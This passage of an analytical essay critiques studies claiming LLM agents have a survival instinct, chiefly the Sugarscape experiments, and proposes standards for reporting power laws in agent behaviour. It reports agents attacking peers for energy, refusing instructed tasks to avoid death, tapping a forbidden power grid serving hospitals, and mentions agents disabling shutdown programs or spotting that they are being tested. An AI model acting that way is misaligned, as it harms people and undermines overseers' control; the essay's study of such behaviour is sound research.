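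A simulated agent trained by trial and reward did almost as well as the mice, reaching the goal in about 80% of runs. It never waited or kept to the walls, and it took an average of 7 steps, compared with 14 for the mice. The mice seem to have traded speed for safety while still pursuing the water. The study is only a partial test of thirst, though, because it didn't compare thirsty mice with mice that had already drunk enough.

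A curve fitted to a log from one condition, like each of the Sugarscape curves, can't show how behavior depends on need. Energy levels varied within the reproduction experiment, so a researcher could compare low-energy agents with high-energy ones. But an agent low on energy is probably also in an area with little food, and it might behave differently for that reason alone. A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the energy level directly.

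*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* compared 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini, which competed over a shared resource, with agents that followed fixed rules in the same game. For each LLM experiment, the researchers picked out the 1% of rule-based runs that matched it best. These runs reproduced the overall course of the resources and the rate of attacks, but not how the LLM agents' behavior changed when the researchers changed the prompt. Fixed preferences, chosen after the fact, were enough to match the totals, so the researchers could distinguish the two kinds of agent only by changing the prompt.

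### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami also ran experiments that put agents in danger. In one, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, and killing the other would add at most another 20. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and agents using the two Gemini models attacked in 50%. One attacker told its target, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

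With no food on the grid, an agent could gain energy only by attacking the other agent or receiving a gift from it, and the prompt lists no energy cost for attacking. A model that chose a listed action that would raise its energy might therefore attack even without a drive to stay alive. Trials with well-fed pairs would help separate these explanations. GPT-4o agents also attacked occasionally in a larger experiment with food, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of hunger.

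Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the trials with "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They suggest that its earlier attacks may therefore reflect "genuine survival instincts rather than strategic game-playing".

This explanation is plausible, but a survival instinct seems able to explain any outcome, so the one that occurred is weak evidence for it. An agent that wanted to live might relax if it learned that death was only part of a game. If it was also reluctant to kill, it might instead attack more often, because killing in a game harms nobody. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50%, which could mean that its instinct was too strong for the new sentence to affect or that it had treated the situation as a game all along.

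The new sentence may also have changed the kind of text the model was continuing. A story about starvation is likely to continue differently from instructions for a game, and a model can continue either without caring what happens to its character. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack rate fell from 50% to zero in the table, but Masumori and Ikegami describe the reverse in their text.

The samples are also very small. The reported percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Across the three models that ever attacked, attacks fell from 11 of 18 trials to 4 of 18, with a p-value of about 0.04, so the sentence probably had an effect.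 With the same rates and 12 trials per condition, the p-value for GPT-4o alone would have been about 0.003.

To show why the sentence lowered the attack rate, a researcher would need to try many other sentences, such as "You are an agent on a grid" or "You are a character in a novel", rather than run more trials with the same one. If wordings unrelated to whether death was real changed the attack rate just as much, the original drop would be weak evidence of a survival drive. Masumori and Ikegami found that softer words for killing made little difference, but they report no rates for those trials.

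### A treasure behind poison

The other experiment comes closer to testing whether an agent will give something up to satisfy a drive. Masumori and Ikegami instructed agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version, a poison zone lay across the route, and the prompt included a warning that any agent stepping on it would die soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial without the poison but in only 33.3% of trials with it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. Across all eight models, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31 of 48, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

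However, a dead agent can't collect treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might also avoid the poison. With poison in the way, the three fully compliant models advanced an average of 6.7 cells, about half as far as on the safe route. They may have died before reaching the treasure, although the paper doesn't define compliance or give the treasure's distance. If they did, the task was impossible and an agent that turned back gave up nothing. In a better version, the agent could deliver the treasure but would die afterward, so only an agent trying to stay alive would have a reason to refuse.

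GPT-4o-mini is a poor example of refusal. It complied in two of six trials with the poison, but in only three of six without it. Masumori and Ikegami also measured hesitation by counting actions near the edge of the zone that didn't take the agent north, such as sideways moves. GPT-4o-mini averaged 11.3 of these with the poison and 9.3 on the safe route. Much of its hesitation may have been aimless wandering. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross but averaged only 1.0 of these actions, so refusal and hesitation did not always go together.

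A drive should affect behavior in more than one situation. The two experiments used the same eight models, so we can compare each model's behavior across them. The table gives the number of trials out of six, using the original prompt for the scarcity experiment.

| Model | Attacked when starving | Shared when starving | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
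| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Only GPT-4o usually put itself first in both experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but went into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away while starving, yet usually refused to risk the poison. This pattern is hard to explain with a single survival drive that varies in strength between models.

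Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented decision-making, because they count reproduction and concern for the group as well as self-preservation. By that standard, killing a neighbor and feeding one both support the claim, and few things an agent could do on this grid would count against it.

### Acting out survival

Masumori and Ikegami offer training text as the source of a survival instinct, but the same text also supports a simpler explanation. A model can continue a story about a starving character, including the part where the character turns on a companion, without having a drive.

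*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't share, repeats mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes to use language. The paper compares language models to actors. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, and even improvise new scenes, without revealing what they want or how they behave offstage.

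A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's best-known long utterance had 16 signs, most of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suspected that the apes kept signing until they got what they wanted.

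The Sugarscape study avoids some of these mistakes, since it reports rates as well as striking quotations and compares safe routes with dangerous ones. But its prompt mentions death and descendants, and the agents may be picking up cues from this, much as Nim did from his trainers.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for experiments with conflicting instructions. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then given information that another is better. Nobody would call it dangerous for wavering between them. The equivalent for the poison experiment would be a route across wet cement with a sign asking people to keep off. If GPT-4o stopped at the cement as often as at the poison, its refusals would be evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions, not of a survival drive.

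What an agent writes can also differ from what it does. Han, Espinosa and colleagues put an agent running on ChatGPT-4 in a simulated version of their mouse arena. It wrote that it was "Moving cautiously towards the goal", but often took direct, risky routes like those the trained agents took. The researchers ran only a few trials because of the cost, and the model is now old. Even so, the example is a reason not to treat an agent's stated fear as a measure of its caution.

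Tests for sentience, the capacity to have feelings, face a related difficulty. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, point out in an essay quoted by LSE (2023) that convincing users it is sentient could help an AI system achieve many of its objectives, even if it felt nothing. They call this the "gaming problem" in *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals* (2024).

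Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024) describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that display expressions of pain when doctors in training press on them. These expressions would be good evidence of pain in a person, but they are worthless as evidence in the robots because someone programmed them to imitate people. Birch argues that language models' fluent talk about feelings isn't evidence that they have any, because they learn from a vast amount of text about human feelings. He would look for evidence in the computations inside the model, although researchers can't yet read these reliably.

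One proposed way to avoid this problem is to test only systems that have never had access to information about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains why this fails for language models. A model presumably couldn't understand the test without having encountered language about consciousness, but if it had, it might be able to imitate the right answers.

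The problem is less severe for drives than for sentience because a drive, unlike a private feeling, has consequences that others can observe. If an agent consistently gave up other goals to stay active, in settings that looked nothing like a survival story, that would be good evidence of a drive, regardless of how the agent acquired it. A researcher could rewrite the Sugarscape rules with invented words, so that an agent whose "zeb" falls below zero leaves the grid permanently. This would keep the consequences the same but give the agent far fewer cues from human stories. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a post on Meditations on Digital Minds, likewise argues that researchers may solve the gaming problem without giving up on behavioral evidence.

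### Learned behavior can still matter

Someone concerned with safety might reply that the origin of the behavior doesn't matter, because an agent that refuses an order in imitation of a frightened person has still refused it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, takes a similar view of habits that models show when they have nothing to do. He thinks these habits probably come from training data and the models' design but could still help predict how agents behave when their instructions are unclear.

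Szeider gave agents running on six models a memory, told them they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each model three times. The agents invented projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on themselves in four, and philosophized about their own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 agents invented projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 agents philosophized in every run. None of the three patterns centered on staying active, but this is only slight evidence against a survival drive, because nothing threatened the agents. The consistency across runs of these three models does show that models can have stable habits without an assigned goal.

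The reply is a good reason to study self-preserving behavior, but it doesn't justify calling the behavior an instinct. For safety, the important question is when the behavior occurs, and "instinct" suggests that it occurs almost everywhere. Experiments in other simulated worlds show that the behavior can depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

In *The Energy Society*, agents use up energy as they generate text and shut down when they run out. The prompt gives staying active as their main motivation. When the researchers changed the agents' other objective from maximizing their own energy to maximizing the group's, agents began donating energy to reactivate others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. Changing the stated objective was enough to make some agents give up their own survival, although shutting down is less final than death because a donation can bring an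 agent back.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) ran something close to a deprivation test by varying how much power agents had. Groups of four agents had to survive for 13 turns, and each agent used 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity substantially increased unethical behavior in nearly half of the 11 models.

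Some models tapped the grid even when they started with enough power to last all 13 turns, in some cases up to 36 times per simulation. Each tap yields 10 units, so 36 taps would supply 360 units. Four agents need only 52 in total, so the need to survive can't explain that much tapping. Other models almost never tapped the grid, however scarce power became. And because survival was the agents' assigned goal, even the models that responded to scarcity may have been following instructions.

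### Adding up weak signatures

Someone who believes the agents have a survival instinct could accept that each piece of evidence is weak but argue that together the pieces make a strong case. The study reports power laws, attacks, refusals and talk of survival, and an instinct would explain them all. Biologists often reason this way. In an essay excerpted by YFile (2023), Andrews and Birch write that no single test settles whether an animal is sentient, and that the case rests on many different markers. Birch compares this to a doctor diagnosing an illness from varied symptoms.

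He also explains that the method assumes the markers, taken together, are much more likely if the animal is sentient than if it isn't. That is reasonable for an animal, which knows nothing of the researchers' criteria, but less so for a language model. Its training text describes how people recognize feelings in one another, and training on that text could produce many of the markers at once.

Suppose that five signs of a survival drive each appear in 90% of agents that have one and 30% of agents that don't. If the signs are independent, each one triples the odds that an agent has the drive. Seeing all five multiplies the odds by 243, which raises a probability of 10% to about 96%. If the signs instead always appear together, because they all depend on whether the model is continuing a survival story, seeing all five only triples the odds, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

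Even independent signs add little if agents without a drive usually show them too. If each sign appeared in 90% of agents with a drive and 80% of agents without one, it would take 19 such signs to raise the probability that an agent has a drive from 10% to just over 50%.

The mouse study shows how one cause can produce several signs. Han, Espinosa and colleagues changed how their simulated agent learned, so that bad experiences counted for more and uncertain situations became less attractive. The agent then waited in about 32% of runs, up from zero and close to the mice's 28%. Its average run lengthened from 7 steps to almost 14, and the overlap between the places it and the mice visited rose from 21% to 86%. Someone who saw only these results might count three separate signs of mouse-like fear, although all three came from the same changes to the training.

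Missing signs must also count as evidence against a drive. In the example with five signs, an agent with a drive lacks a given sign 10% of the time, and an agent without one lacks it 70% of the time. A single missing sign therefore divides the odds of a drive by seven, which cancels most of the support from two present signs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's attacks count as evidence for a survival drive, its walking into poison must count as evidence against one.

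Another problem is that the Sugarscape signatures come from different models. GPT-4o provides the best evidence of self-preservation, but Masumori and Ikegami fitted the curves for Taylor's law and for stays only to GPT-4o-mini's behavior. GPT-4o-mini never attacked in the scarcity experiment, with or without the sentence about a game, and the poison made little difference to how often it complied.

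## What should evaluators require before reporting a power law as a finding?

No published guidance seems to cover power laws in the behavior of AI agents. The closest is general advice on testing language models, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which draws on the work of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and omits tests of how they tend to behave, the category that includes claims about drives. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, presents a 2026 draft that covers only automated benchmarks.

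A standard for power laws therefore has to combine this advice with methods from statistics and ecology. The following seven steps are a proposal, not an established standard:

1. Define the variable, the exclusions and the prediction before collecting data.
2. Publish the number of events, their range and the raw logs.
3. Compare the power law with rival distributions.
4. Run null agents in the same environment and analyze them in the same way.
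5. Treat each run of the simulation, not each event, as one observation.
6. State a result that would count against the claim.
7. Change the agents' situation and test whether the curve changes as predicted.

### Decisions to make in advance

The Network describes preregistration as best practice. Researchers describe their planned experiments, and even draft their report, and get both approved before they start working with the model.

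Researchers can analyze the same log in many ways. Someone measuring stays on the Sugarscape grid has to decide whether reproducing ends a stay, whether to keep stays cut short by the end of the run, whether to include agents born partway through, whether to pool all the agents, and whether to fix x_min at one step. Five yes-or-no decisions allow 32 different analyses. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a convincing power law by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 81%. The analyses overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

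Evaluators should take particular care when excluding runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) drops incomplete runs in a worked example. That is sensible when the question is whether an agent refused a hacking exercise. But in a survival simulation, a run may be incomplete because every agent died early, and dropping such runs would leave only those in which agents lived.

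The prediction should include numbers, such as an α between 3.5 and 4.5 for stays of 1 to 30 steps. If the logs already exist, researchers can hold some back. The Network recommends using separate data for exploring, adjusting the method and producing the final result, and not looking at the final set until the method is settled. With agents, it is best to divide the data by whole runs, because stays from the same run share the same food and conversations.

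### What to publish

A report should give the number of runs, agents and events, the number of events above x_min, and the smallest and largest values. The Network also advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the model read and wrote, and to record the model version, settings and exact code version. With such a record, readers could tell which model and prompt produced the Taylor's law fit in the Sugarscape study.

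Small details in a log can matter. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety test for agents, contained a file path with the word "benchmark". Models could tell from this that they were in a test, and researchers noticed only later.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends sharing as much as possible but withholding details that could help someone misuse a model. Logs of agents moving around a grid are unlikely to contain such details. The post also proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A similar calculation for GPT-4o's five attacks in six starvation trials gives 44% to 97%.

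Evaluators should compare the power law with at least an exponential, a lognormal and a truncated power law, and also with a mixture if the agents may differ from each other. Researchers often skip this comparison. Only ten of the 24 ecology papers that James and Plank reviewed compared the power law with any other distribution, and at least two of those used an invalid method.

### Null agents

Three of the null agents are simple programs: a random walker, a persistent walker and a greedy program that heads for the nearest visible food. Each also needs a fixed chance of pausing so that it produces stays. These programs never call a language model, so a researcher can run them thousands of times on the same grid, with the same number of agents and the same analysis code. Suppose the greedy program's stays gave an α between 3.6 and 4.5 in 95% of runs. An α of 4.03 from LLM agents would then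 not be evidence that they decide when to stay in a more complex way than the greedy program does.

Other null agents use the original model with its memory cleared or the survival words in its prompt replaced, and their results are harder to interpret. If the curve disappears when the prompt no longer mentions death, the wording helped to cause it. But if it remains, someone who believes in the drive can reply that a real drive wouldn't depend on the wording. Because only the programmed agents are certain to lack a drive, the altered LLM agents are better for finding out what causes a curve than for estimating how often it appears without a drive.

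### Counting runs instead of events

Because the agents in a run affect each other, even 10,000 stays from one run can't show how much another run would differ.

If ten runs of 1,000 stays each give exponents with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean exponent has a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval that extends about 0.36 on either side. Pooling all 10,000 stays and treating them as independent would give an interval that extends only about 0.09 on either side, a quarter of the correct width.

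*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a statistical model can divide the variation in test results among its sources. For stays, the sources would be differences between runs, between agents in a run, and between one agent's stays. The Network notes that a model's replies can vary even when its randomness setting is zero, so runs with identical starting positions show how much of the variation comes from the model.

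The number of runs also limits what a comparison can show. With three runs in each of two conditions, a standard two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run in one condition has a higher exponent than every run in the other. With five runs in each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

### Predictions that can fail

Researchers should write down both the prediction and a result that would make them drop the claim. For stays, they might agree not to cite the curve as evidence of a survival drive if the greedy program gives a similar exponent, or if the exponent for LLM agents is the same whether the agents are starving or full.

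Researchers can then test a change in the agents' situation. For example, they could place agents two moves from food and predict that those low on energy will leave their cells sooner than those with plenty. The greedy program should behave the same way in both groups, so if only the LLM agents change as predicted, the greedy program can't explain the result. The LLM agents might still simply be responding sensibly to reading that their energy is low. To rule that out, researchers need the behavioral tests, such as whether an agent will abandon a task to stay alive.

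### Matching the wording to the evidence

Clauset and colleagues write that researchers can rarely, if ever, be certain that data come from a power law, and can say at most that the data are consistent with one. The table applies the same caution to claims about agents.

| What the researchers have shown | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Large values are clearly more common than an exponential allows | "Heavy-tailed" |
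| The power law also passes a test of fit, and no rival fits clearly better | "Consistent with a power law" |
| Null agents in the same environment also fail to produce the curve across repeated runs | "Not reproduced by these nulls", with a list of them |
| The curve also changes as predicted when the agents' situation changes, and the null agents' curve does not | "Responds as a drive predicts" |

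If the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, they should add "exploratory" to any description they use from the table. The table omits "has a survival instinct" because a curve alone can't support it.

Taylor's law needs slightly different wording at the lower levels because it describes a relation between groups rather than a tail. Researchers can first write that the variance rises with the mean. If a power law fits at least as well as alternatives such as a quadratic formula, they can then write that the data are consistent with Taylor's law.

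### The Sugarscape study's three claims

The next table applies the seven steps to Masumori and Ikegami's scaling results. "Unmet" means they did less than the step requires or left out something it requires them to publish. "Unreported" means they may have done the step without mentioning it.

| Step | More long movements than a random walk | Taylor's law for energy at reproduction | Power-law stays, exponential moves |
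|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, exclusions and prediction set in advance | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| Event counts, range and raw logs published | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Rival distributions compared | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| Null agents run | Unmet (random walk only) | Unreported | Unreported |
| Runs treated as the observations | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
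| Contrary result stated | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Predicted change tested | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |

The movement result comes closest to meeting any of the requirements, because it has a null model. Many published power laws would also meet few or none of them.

So far, the study supports saying that its agents made more long movements than a random walk would and that the variance of their energy at reproduction rose with the mean. The stays shouldn't be described even as "heavy-tailed" until someone can check the fit.

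Masumori and Ikegami could fill in much of the table without running another LLM agent. Publishing their logs would provide the event counts and let anyone compare rival distributions. The programmed null agents don't use an LLM. Only the tests that change the prompts or the agents' situation require the original models, which will not be available for much longer.

### When a power law is informative

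A power law is much stronger evidence for an explanation that predicts its exponent in advance. Suppose researchers reran saved prompts to test whether agents' notes keep them in place. If agents left on the next step 30% of the time after ten steps in place and 15% after 20, their chance of leaving would be about 3 divided by the number of steps they had stayed. That predicts a power-law tail with an α of about 4 before anyone fits a curve to the lengths of the stays. If the chance of leaving leveled off at 10% instead, the same reasoning would predict an exponential tail, so the observed tail would help decide between the two explanations.

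An exponent that changes as predicted is also informative. In Han and colleagues' model, for example, α fell as the walkers ate a larger share of the regrowing food. Researchers could vary how fast food regrows for LLM agents and check whether the exponent for their movements also falls as they eat a larger share. If it rose instead, food depletion would be a poor explanation of the curve.

Allegri and colleagues take a similar view. They trace the scaling laws they studied to sampling, but accept that particular exponents may still depend on how a system works. Within each data set, the tail exponents of different samples stayed close to a typical value. Their null model doesn't explain why that value differs from one system to another.

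When one pattern has too many explanations, ecologists can require a single model to reproduce several observed patterns at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents this as a general strategy for simulating systems such as ecosystems, markets and cities. Each pattern may be easy to match alone, but together they can rule out most models. If each of four patterns independently ruled out two-thirds of the candidates, only about one in 81 would survive.

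A model of the Sugarscape agents would have to match the cluster of reproductions near 150 units, the Taylor's law line, the stays and the moves, all with the same settings. A greedy program with random pauses could probably match the stays if someone adjusted how often it paused. But the pauses would also change how much energy it collected between reproductions, which might spoil its match to the Taylor's law line.

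The survival instinct explanation would have to pass the same test, but evaluators can't test it until someone turns it into a model that predicts these patterns.

### Heavy tails and the cost of rare events

A heavy tail can matter to anyone running AI agents, whatever caused it. If each task costs at least $1 in computing and the costs follow a power law with α = 2, the share of tasks that cost at least x dollars is 1/x. Out of 1,000 tasks, about 100 will cost $10 or more, ten will cost $100 or more, and one will cost $1,000 or more.

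A typical batch of 1,000 tasks would cost about $8,700, and its most expensive task would cost about $1,440, or 17% of the total. In about one in nine batches, a single task would cost more than all the others combined. If the costs followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the most expensive task would typically cost about $60, less than 1% of the total.

The table shows how quickly this changes with α. All the figures are approximate.

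| α | Most expensive of 1,000 tasks | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $8,900 | $29,500 | 30% |
| 2.0 | $1,440 | $8,700 | 17% |
| 2.2 | $430 | $4,600 | 9% |
| 3.0 | $38 | $2,000 | 2% |

A small pilot can't determine which row applies. With 50 tasks and a true α of 2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.14, so an estimate of 1.8 or 2.2 would be unsurprising. The forecasts for 1,000 tasks from those two estimates would differ by a factor of more than six.

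The average cost per task is also unstable. At α = 2, the theoretical average is infinite, so the observed average tends to rise as an operator runs more tasks. It would typically be about $8.70 after 1,000 tasks and $15.60 after a million.

The Network suggests using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. But when the tail is this heavy, the worst case so far is a poor guide to the next one. There is about a 9% chance that one of the next 1,000 tasks will cost more than ten times as much as the most expensive of the previous 1,000.

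A spending limit is more useful here than a better estimate of the average. If the program stopped any task that reached $100, it would interrupt about ten tasks in each batch. The batch total would average about $5,600 and usually fall within $800 of that.

### Is the standard too expensive?

Researchers exploring a new simulation may object that seven steps are too many. Running LLM agents is expensive, and 20 runs of the Sugarscape reproduction experiment would have cost about 20 times as much as one.

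Researchers can explore without meeting this standard, which applies only to reporting a finding. Dubois and colleagues treat exploration as a normal part of analyzing logs but add that it isn't rigorous evidence by itself. Even while exploring, researchers can save the logs and count the events with almost no effort.

Careful design can also get more evidence from a small budget. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* began with 96 combinations of settings and ran each only once to save money. Half of the runs let agents see their neighbors' resources, so the paper could still compare 48 runs with 48. Attacks were almost three times as common when agents had this information. The two halves ran on different computers, which is a small weakness. The paper then concentrated on the most interesting settings and repeated one later experiment five times per condition.

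Shorter runs would save money in a growing population. If the number of agents doubles every 20 steps, most of the calls to the model come near the end. Stopping after 160 steps instead of 200 would cut the cost to about a quarter, so a researcher could do four runs for the same money. But shorter runs cut off more of the long stays.

The full standard may still be too expensive for a small team. The Network acknowledges that it doesn't know which practices evaluators should prioritize when money is short. For power laws, publishing the logs is a good first step because others can then compare rival distributions and run the programmed null agents themselves.

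### Could waiting for proof miss a real danger?

A stronger objection is that an AI agent with a survival drive could do serious harm while researchers were still repeating their runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the amount of proof needed depends on the purpose of the analysis. When the purpose is safety, a few confirmed incidents may be enough. If a coding agent deletes a database, an evaluator can confirm the deletion in the log and report it without estimating how often it happens. They advise evaluators looking for such rare events to focus on not missing any.

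The same applies to self-preservation. If an agent disables the program meant to shut it down, the evaluator should report it immediately. Masumori and Ikegami were right to report that some of their agents killed others for energy, even though they ran few trials. The seven steps apply only to conclusions drawn from a curve, so researchers may report what an agent did without completing them.

A curve might occasionally be the only early sign of a survival drive, and researchers could still publish it as "heavy-tailed, cause unknown" and start testing. But a curve that is nearly as common in agents without a drive should seldom affect a decision about safety, because it barely changes the estimate of how likely a drive is. If a developer already thinks a survival drive is likely enough to justify keeping an agent away from its own off switch, the developer should do so before anyone fits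 a curve.
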